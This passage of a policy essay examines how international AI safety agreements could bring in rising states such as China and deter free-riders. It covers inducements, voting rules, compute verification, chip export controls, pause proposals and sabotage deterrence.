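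The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. The list of countries with duties under the protocol dated from 1992 and did not change to reflect this.

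The 2015 Paris Agreement ended the division by having every member set its own pledge. China said its emissions would peak around 2030, and in 2025 it promised to cut them to 7 to 10 per cent below the peak by 2035. No member faces a penalty for missing its target. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2017, rejoined in 2021 and announced its withdrawal again in 2025.

The Paris Agreement shows that a rising state will accept the same form of duty as everyone else when it can decide what that duty requires of it. An AI safety agreement could use the same approach for research budgets or incident reports, where contributions add up and even a modest pledge is useful. The approach would be a poor model for restraint in developing frontier AI, because one government that grants itself a generous exception can undo the caution of the rest.

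### Some technology in return for some restraint

All of these states bargained over a technology that already existed. In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager, who also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, use a model of two states to examine whether a leader and a follower could strike an NPT-like bargain before either has the most dangerous form of AI.

In each round, a state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and may yield a discovery. Any discovery at the frontier may be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Until the race ends, ordinary discoveries earn money. A state keeps all the income from a discovery that only it has made, and the two states split the income once both have made the discovery.

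Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks its promise, both race from then on. If both keep the bargain, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the follower receives tested technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the follower would have caused.

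In one example, an active state has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. The payoffs are 0.9 per round for an ordinary discovery, 1 per round for winning the race, and −4 for losing it.

| Follower's distance behind | Follower's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Races | Willing to share | Race |
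| Two discoveries | Accepts the bargain | Shares | No race |
| Three or more | Willing to accept | Withholds | Race |

A follower one step behind is too likely to win to give up, while a leader three steps ahead is too unlikely to lose to keep sharing its discoveries. In the model, a leader that withholds one discovery keeps 0.45 per round, worth about 8.6 in total after discounting later rounds. It would lose only about 6.4 by racing a follower too far behind to win, so it shares only if a real risk of defeat raises that expected loss enough to make up the difference.

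The distant follower races anyway, because catching up on old discoveries is profitable. In each round it spends 1 and expects to lose 0.25 through its own accidents but gain about 3.4 in future income.

Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is transformative, high stakes and a moderate income from ordinary discoveries. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per round instead of 4, the leader never shares, however close the follower is. If ordinary discoveries earn little, a follower far enough behind stays out of the race, and if they earn a great deal, no gap produces the effect.

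The condition on income looks hard to meet in 2026, because American and Chinese companies already sell ordinary advances for large sums. This gives the follower a reason to keep researching and the leader a reason not to share its technology. Nobody can measure the US-China gap in the model's units, so nobody can say whether a seven-month gap is the right size.

The bargain also requires the follower to give up transformative AI altogether, and the game ends once the leader has it. Nothing then binds the leader to treat the follower well. Many states without nuclear weapons could accept a similar bargain because they had allies to protect them, but China has no such protector.

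### Why cash can fail where technology works

The leader could pay the follower to stop racing. In the model, the gap between them then widens with each discovery, because the follower neither does research nor receives anything it could build on. As the follower's threat to rejoin the race weakens, the leader will pay less and less. A follower that can foresee the last payment has a reason to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this and stops paying earlier. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the follower close enough to race again. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last for a long time.

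Technology transfers are a credible incentive but also a dangerous one, because they keep the gap between leader and follower constant only if the follower has really stopped its own research. If it hasn't, the transfers help it catch up. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that sharing some AI technologies could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, by raising its chance of winning.

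The speed a follower gains depends on what it receives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader halted, this follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly advancing during a pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

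Joint safety research, by contrast, lengthens a mutual pause in the same model. The pause can last 18.9 months before growing stocks of compute leave too little time to respond to cheating, or 25.5 months if both states also carry out matching, verified safety research. Gan chose these values to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data. The comparison still gives a leader reason to offer safety research freely and compute only with great care.

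### What states far behind would want

Proposals for AI inducements mostly involve sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the revenue from those systems. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying such benefits to participation in safety agreements. Subsidised access, or applications for farming and health care, would appeal to poor countries, which could not easily buy these things themselves. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. However, about a third of the world's people would first need a reliable internet connection.

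Competition weakens this offer. A government that can download a strong Chinese open-weight model for free has less reason to accept American conditions for using a closed one. Access then mainly attracts governments when the system is well ahead of free models, and those are the systems a leading state is most reluctant to share.

Supervised compute is a stronger incentive for countries with money and ambition. It works best through the cloud, since a provider cannot take back chips it has shipped. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that even reluctant states would join a non-proliferation regime to keep their supply of advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are large importers that might resent limits, and controls also encourage smuggling. The Gulf states are probably the clearest case of governments that want US technology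 they cannot yet make themselves.

Promises of money are flexible but hard to believe. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Another proposal is a global fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Potential recipients have reason to doubt such promises, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also point out that a country that plans around shared benefits may end up worse off than before if the giver withdraws them.

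### What would tempt a state near the frontier

China already builds strong models, trains its own researchers and has capital to invest, so it would gain little from most of these offers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their assistants in China in January 2025. Access to them would be convenient for Chinese users but would hardly persuade a government to accept limits on its own companies.

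| Inducement | Appeal to a state far behind | Appeal to China |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applications and cheap access | High, if people can get online | Low |
| Training and local AI projects | High | Low |
| Supervised compute | High for ambitious importers such as the Gulf states | High, if nobody can switch it off at will |
| A share of AI profits | High, if believable | Modest, mainly as insurance against losing |
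| A joint frontier laboratory | High | Low if it must close its own, higher if it is an equal owner |
| Joint safety research | Modest | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, but the row on compute follows from China's position. China most conspicuously lacks chips, so they are the most attractive thing the United States could offer and, on Gan's figures, the most dangerous. American export controls exist to prevent this transfer.

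*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible way round the problem. Chips would carry built-in rules on what they may run, and changing those rules would require approval from several major states. China could receive chips that block forbidden training runs, and the United States could not rewrite the rules alone. The chips would also bind American data centres, which Beijing may value more than the hardware. The technique needs much more research, and a global system for controlling computing would have great potential for abuse, as the paper acknowledges.

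Proposals for joint laboratories differ widely in scope. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a plan for a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A country with no frontier developers would gain a part in frontier development, while China and the United States would have to hand over the work of their leading companies. A laboratory limited to safety research would require them to give up much less, but would also give them less reason to join.

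Sharing wealth might also help bring China into an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* implies that two evenly matched states can agree to pause more easily if the loser of a race still gets something. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe.

China would have to believe that the sharing would continue after America had won. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a discouraging precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors reported that Iran was still complying. Benefits that arrive in instalments alongside the restraint, or that the giver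 cannot take back, would be more convincing than a promise about the distant future.

### Votes, seats and authorship

A rising state may care less about what the members give it than about whether it has to ask them for it. Its standing depends on how many votes it has, whether it can block decisions and whether it helped write the rules. China's experience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how slowly an existing institution can change a member's standing.

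Each IMF member has a quota, which largely determines how much it pays in and how many votes it has. In 2010 the members agreed to raise China's share of quotas from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. The change needed approval from the US Congress, which did not give it until December 2015. By then China produced about 15 per cent of world output. The United States kept more than 16 per cent of the votes, enough to block on its own any decision that requires 85 per cent. In 2023 the members agreed to increase all quotas by half without changing the shares.

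While that reform was pending in Washington, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Xi Jinping proposed it in October 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital. Britain, France and Germany joined despite American misgivings, and India became the second-largest shareholder. The United States and Japan stayed out. The most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, and China held about 26 per cent, which gave it the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF.

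The new bank adopted environmental and social standards much like the World Bank's and financed many of its early projects jointly with existing lenders. The IMF's delay was not the only reason for the bank's creation. China also had savings to invest, construction companies that wanted work and a wish for influence in Asia. The episode suggests that a rising state whose share in an existing institution is kept small can still write rules elsewhere once it has the means. China's founding of WAICO may follow the same pattern.

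Arms control bodies recognise capability in other ways. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the remaining 22. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons also reserves some council seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in each region. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the leading states in AI permanent seats or extra decision-making power.

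Governments would find it hard to agree on a formula for dividing votes, because each would prefer the measure on which it does better. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would have about 16 for every one of China's and could always outvote it. If they were based on the ability of each country's best models, the two countries would have nearly the same number.

The ozone fund avoided this problem. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a majority in each group as well as two-thirds overall. An AI body could require a majority among states with frontier developers and a majority among states without them. The United States and China could both sit in the first group without settling which of them should have more influence.

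Status has limits as an inducement. Japan helped to negotiate the Washington treaty as one of the five great naval powers, but left when the terms no longer suited its ambitions. Membership can also help a discontented state obstruct an agreement. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, and they decide everything by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its membership to hold up additions to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

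### Whether inclusion weakens the rules or rewards delay

Russia's conduct supports the fear that a wider membership means weaker rules. A consensus rule would be a particular problem for an AI agreement because, according to Scholefield and colleagues, some researchers want to revise limits on training compute as often as every couple of months. A single member could block revisions and leave the limits years out of date.

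Governments made room for rising states in the Paris Agreement by lowering what it required of everyone. In the Montreal Protocol, they kept the same final limit for all countries but gave poorer ones longer to reach it. They also tightened the cuts for rich countries at the same London meeting that created the protocol's fund for poorer ones. Including rising states need not weaken a rule if the concessions concern timing, money and votes, and the final limit stays the same.

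The complaint about delay is harder to answer. China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty for its first few years and got a fund that the countries joining in 1987 had not been offered. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test and got civilian nuclear trade on terms that no other state outside the NPT had. Other governments could reasonably conclude that holding out gets better terms. The delay did little harm to the ozone layer because the two countries used so few CFCs at the time. In AI, a few years could cover a large part of the dangerous period. In Gan's scenario, AI takes only 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field.

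Members can reduce the reward for waiting by offering the best terms only to states that join early. They can also pay for verified results instead of promises, but they have to choose those results carefully. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some refrigerant factories earned so much from destroying a by-product, a potent greenhouse gas, that they had reason to produce more of it.

The way an agreement defines its exceptions may matter most. Kyoto exempted countries by name, so China kept its exemption as it became the world's largest emitter. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay only while their consumption of the controlled chemicals stayed below a set level. An AI agreement could similarly base a country's duties on the compute or capability of the models its companies train. India or Saudi Arabia would take on the heavier duties only on reaching a set threshold, and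 could receive help until then. China's leading developers are already close to the frontier, so China would have those duties from the start and would need a different reason to sign.

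## Detecting and punishing free-riders

A state can accept money, technology and votes and still break its promise. A penalty will deter it only if the other members are likely to catch it and then likely to act. Suppose a state would gain 20 from secret training and lose 50 if punished. If the others have an 80 per cent chance of catching it and then a 40 per cent chance of imposing the penalty, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.4 × 50 = 16, which is less than the gain, so it cheats. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 20, which equals the gain. With detection still at 80 per cent, a 60 per cent chance of punishment would raise the expected loss to 24, which exceeds the gain.

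### What inspectors can count

Most proposed treaties limit compute, which Scholefield and colleagues, quoting other researchers, describe as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The treaties they reviewed would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of operations, which varies by treaty from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a developer used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Inspectors have no comparable way to count research ideas, or to tell whether a state that reports no AI accidents has had none.

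*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what monitored chips are doing. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) also rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

Existing chips are the weak point in detecting free-riders. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may be truly unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and the ones it found held 15 per cent of the chips.

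A data centre's cooling equipment makes it recognisable in satellite images. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The table compares sites of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The last column uses an estimate by the statistician William Fithian, in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that OpenAI trained its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that a site with a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long.

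| Size of site | Power | How visible it is | Time to repeat Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | About 100 MW | Difficult to hide | 4 to 6 months |
| 10,000 chips | About 10 MW | Usually visible, unless the owner conceals it | 3 to 5 years |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 MW | Has cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's | 33 to 50 years |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | More than 300 years |

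At present, a site small enough to escape detection by satellite is too small to train a frontier model quickly. Better algorithms will weaken this protection. If they halved the necessary compute every year, then two years from now a 10,000-chip site could repeat Astra's training in 10 to 15 months. A small hidden site can also be useful for other work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state could do forbidden research on secret chips and then use the results in a large training run on monitored ones.

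This makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* argues for a low one, because AI models already speed up the development of their successors. A cheater that starts from a weaker model has further to go, so the other parties have more time to respond. But a low limit requires inspectors to find smaller training runs.

Inspectors may be able to check declared data centres without reading any code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that AI chips drew and trained a monitor only on examples of permitted work. When Kimpson hid training among declared work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that error rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips and a monitor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an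 hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when thousands of chips set off alarms together. A more serious weakness is that an operator who secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning may be able to hide later training from it.

### How inspections worked in earlier agreements

Wasil and colleagues compared the inspection powers in several security agreements and what happened when a member broke the rules.

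| Agreement | Inspection powers | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report a state to the UN Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear programme, exposed by an opposition group in 2002 | UN sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Satellites, exchanges of data and visits, with a permanent presence at some sites under the first treaty | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
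| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits, and "challenge" inspections at 12 hours' notice | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Syria lost some membership rights, and Russia blocked stronger action at the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people | Defectors exposed it in 1989 and 1992 |

People with inside knowledge exposed the Iranian and Soviet programmes, so an AI treaty would need to protect whistleblowers as well as give inspectors access. A frontier AI project needs many engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, although the Soviet Union kept a far larger workforce quiet for years.

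States can also leave strong inspection powers unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop one. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for biological weapons inspections. It raised two objections that would also apply to AI: a cheater could still hide work at undeclared sites, and inspections could expose companies' secrets.

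Inspectors can report a breach, but they usually depend on someone else to punish it. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. Referral might work against a small state without a powerful protector. If the United States or China broke an agreement, the other's main remedy would be to stop complying too, as the United States did when it revoked Russian inspectors' visas under the New START nuclear treaty.

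Ending cooperation would help the injured state only if it still had time to catch up. In Gan's model of a pause, deterrence fails if a secret advance would close the gap in less than about seven months, because monitoring then costs more than the two countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost would rule out any agreement.

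### How a climate club makes outsiders pay

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to penalize free-riders without relying on the UN. Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A uniform tariff is simpler than one based on the carbon emitted in making each product, and it gives non-members a bigger reason to join.

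Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. No club lasted without a tariff, and stricter agreements needed heavier penalties. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough for nearly every region to join. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve most of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in.

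In the earlier example of ten equal states, each state's restraint costs it 10 and brings every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state therefore loses 7 by joining a coalition that would hold together without it. If each member also charges a tariff that costs an outsider 1, staying out of a four-member coalition costs 4, so nobody else joins. Staying out of an eight-member coalition costs 8, so the last two states join. None of the ten then wants to leave, because leaving would save 7 and cost 9. The same tariff can therefore support a small club or a universal one, depending on how many states join at the start, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits.

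Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against members' tariffs. These tariffs also cost members little to impose, because members collect the revenue and, as a large group of importers, can push down the prices they pay. A ban on selling chips to China differs on both counts, because the seller loses revenue and China can retaliate.

### Chips as the AI counterpart

Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the agreement could hurt it much more than a small tariff would. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, with mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore cut off advanced chips to a country that had no chip industry of its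 own.

The United States began using this power against China in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, it added weaker chips to the restrictions and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, partly to stop resale through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Chips still reached China despite export restrictions. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an American indictment alleging that a California business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. Investigators pieced the known cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips did not report their location.

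Companies could also get around the controls without smuggling. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

The US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips remotely through data centres abroad, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 H100 chips. Linked sites count together. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access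 to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, though certain American companies are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only pre-approved organisations. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. This part of the rule most resembles Nordhaus's club, since it threatens a country's wider trade to make it help with enforcement.

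The threshold of 750 chips is far below what satellites can detect, so the rule relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers. The rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill that would have given it the authority to regulate them.

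American controls also lack an essential feature of a club, a penalty that ends when a country joins, as Nordhaus's tariff does. The United States has not offered to lift its chip controls if China accepts AI safety rules, so the controls may slow China but give it no reason to restrain itself. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider licences under the new rule case by case, but the purpose is to protect American security.

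### Whether the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient

There is good evidence that the controls hold China back. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone. If Chinese companies could easily replace American chips, they would have little reason to rent them abroad or buy them from smugglers. Fithian also thinks China is still a long way from making every part of the supply chain itself, although it has come closer than any other country.

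Compute has a weaker effect on the models themselves. Chinese models trail American ones by only months despite having far less hardware behind them, partly because of distillation and published research. Nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the export controls, since China's companies and chip supply would have developed differently.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips, although that effort began earlier. The Chinese government set up a large investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions. The controls then gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise have rejected as inferior.

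The clearest sign of Beijing's priorities came in early 2026, when it appeared willing to leave its AI developers short of computing power for a time in order to depend less on foreign chips. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January, but Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reported that Beijing restricted purchases to help Chinese chipmakers. By March, Nvidia had stopped making chips for the Chinese market.

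Export controls on chips can slow China now but weaken American influence later. If the United States hopes to trade access to chips for Chinese restraint, it has reason to try before Chinese factories catch up. China has reason to wait until they do, unless it thinks the danger from AI will arrive sooner.

### Rare earths and the cost of punishing

China also controls a supply bottleneck. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and precision machinery, including chipmaking equipment. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips.

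In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers abroad soon ran short of magnets. In October it announced much wider controls, covering some foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The two governments reached a truce at the end of that month, and China suspended the October measures for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the United States suspended that rule until 10 November 2026. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on an American blacklist. China had shown that it could make the United States relax an export control.

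China's influence over minerals will also shrink if China uses it too often. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in mines elsewhere and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to roughly 60 per cent over the next decade. Replacing a supplier of refined metals takes years, but it is probably easier than copying ASML's machines.

Export bans also hurt the companies that lose the sales. When the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration later lifted the block, to the dismay of national security specialists (Phenomenal World, 2025). Such reversals give Beijing reason to think it can wait for a penalty to end.

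A broad pause would affect more of the industry. After AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent in a day, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, and an analyst quoted in the article expected no material slowdown. But the falls suggest that investors and chip companies would lobby against a penalty that cut sales for years.

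A government can make its threats more believable by choosing penalties it can sustain. Members could agree in advance on the response to each type of breach, so that a cheater could not negotiate its way out. They could also stockpile critical minerals before a dispute starts.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence until it is safe. The United States and China would be key members, along with states such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control parts of the chip supply chain. They would move their chips into monitored data centres, stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere.

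States that joined would get access to supervised computing and safe AI applications. Members would ban AI services sold by states that stayed out. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend a year helping to disable its large chip clusters.

The plan assumes that a state without advanced chips cannot make much progress in AI. MIRI admits that a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo the benefits of everyone else's caution. Researchers might move there, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips it needed. Detection is also very difficult, because the agreement would require monitoring clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips, while satellites cannot reliably detect clusters of fewer than about 10,000.

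MIRI responds that better algorithms would take many years to make up for such a shortage of chips. Chips also break down and become obsolete, so a hidden stock would lose value if members tracked all new production. This is persuasive for a small country that starts with few chips, but much less so for China, which has over a million and makes more. The plan therefore works only if China joins at the start.

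### Stopping the production of training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but cannot practically train new ones. Some of these chips might have one model's weights built permanently into their circuits. Existing training chips would stay under supervision until the inference-only chips replaced them.

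Three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which also appeared in Mint. They argue that the plan would let countries keep much of the economic benefit of AI. Scientists could still use training chips for declared research in internationally governed centres.

Unlike the pause Gan modelled, this one would stop both sides from adding compute for training. If factories stopped making training chips and existing chips gradually disappeared, a state that broke out of the pause would first have to rebuild its supply. The warning time would still shrink as algorithms improved, but not because states had accumulated more hardware.

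The main difficulty is a superpower that does not want to pause. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that they studied only a case in which both the United States and China want to pause if they can check on each other. Fithian said that if one openly refused, others could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. The group therefore answers doubts about China mainly by explaining how the two governments could trust each other. Inspections would let each prove that it was complying, and each would know that if it cheated now, it could lose the benefits of cooperation later.

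China might also object that a ten-year pause would preserve the American lead in models. Phasing out training chips would partly offset this, because the United States would lose far more hardware than China, leaving the two closer to equal if the race resumed. Eichengreen and colleagues also acknowledge that the companies with the best models at the start could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them.

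### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The third design does not need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each state would hold back from racing because it expected the others to stop it.

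Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that rivals can detect a dangerous project in advance, can damage it and would rather risk attacking it than let it succeed. Critics doubt that governments could judge when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but there may be no clear sign that a model is about to become decisive. A government might attack a harmless project or wait too long, and a strike on a data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Such a strike would be close to the preventive attack that Karl Mueller warned about.

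They reply that governments can make the threat safer by explaining in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection to calm suspicions. They also think that very large projects would be hard to keep secret from foreign spies because they have many employees and enormous buildings. These measures reduce the chance of a mistake but do not solve the timing problem, especially if much of the progress comes from algorithms.

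Sabotage is also too severe a response to most free-riding. A state would not bomb a data centre because its owner had spent too little on safety research or failed to report an accident. The threat of sabotage might deter a state from rushing to build superintelligence, but members would need milder penalties for other kinds of free-riding.

### Whether the designs can bind China, and who would punish the leader

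China's chip industry affects each design differently. The chip coalition could restrain smaller states, but it needs China as a member and loses much of its power if Chinese factories supply outsiders. The hardwired pause would require inspectors in those factories. They would make it difficult for China to secretly resume making training chips, but could not stop it from leaving the pause openly. Sabotage would still be possible if China made all its own chips, since its data centres would need power and cooling. However, sabotage could lead to war, and China could protect or duplicate its most important sites.

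Punishing the United States would be harder in most respects. It has the most compute, its companies design most AI chips, and its allies hold much of the rest of the supply chain. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea could together seriously damage American chip production, but they depend on the United States for trade and, in most cases, for defence. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the other parties kept supporting the deal but did not penalise Washington.

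American authorities can act quickly against American companies when they want to. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a Commerce Department letter restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic took the model offline within days of its release. But a treaty would have to restrain the same government that made this decision, and another country could not have ordered the restriction.

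China is the only rival with much power to punish the United States itself. It could withhold minerals, and Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that controls on rare earths could help enforce a pause. It could also threaten sabotage or resume its own AI training. Resuming would be the simplest response to write into an agreement. If the United States refused inspections, for example, China's limits could lapse after a fixed number of days. The threat to resume would be believable if China cared more about catching up than about the added danger, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

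## Is China free-riding on AI safety?

Other governments would have to agree that China was free-riding before they could penalise it. American officials accused China of free-riding in other fields long before AI, and those disputes were also about what China's fair share was and who had decided it.

### From "responsible stakeholder" to "free rider"

By 2005 China had joined the World Trade Organization and signed the main ozone and nuclear agreements. Zoellick (2005), then US deputy secretary of state, argued in his speech *Whither China* that membership was no longer enough. He urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" and help maintain the system in which it had prospered.

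Zoellick wanted China to crack down on counterfeiting, show that it was serious about Iran's nuclear programme, and "take more than oil from Sudan" by helping to resolve the crisis in Darfur. China had pledged $150 million to Afghanistan and $25 million to Iraq, but its state companies still held $7 billion of Iraqi debt while other creditors were forgiving theirs. Zoellick later explained (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) that he had cared about the norms of the system as well as its forms.

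President Obama was blunter in August 2014, when a New York Times columnist asked him whether China, the biggest energy investor in Iraq, should do more there. He replied that the Chinese "have been free riders for the last 30 years". CNAS's *When it Comes to Nonproliferation, China Has Been a 'Free Rider'* (2014) extended the complaint to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

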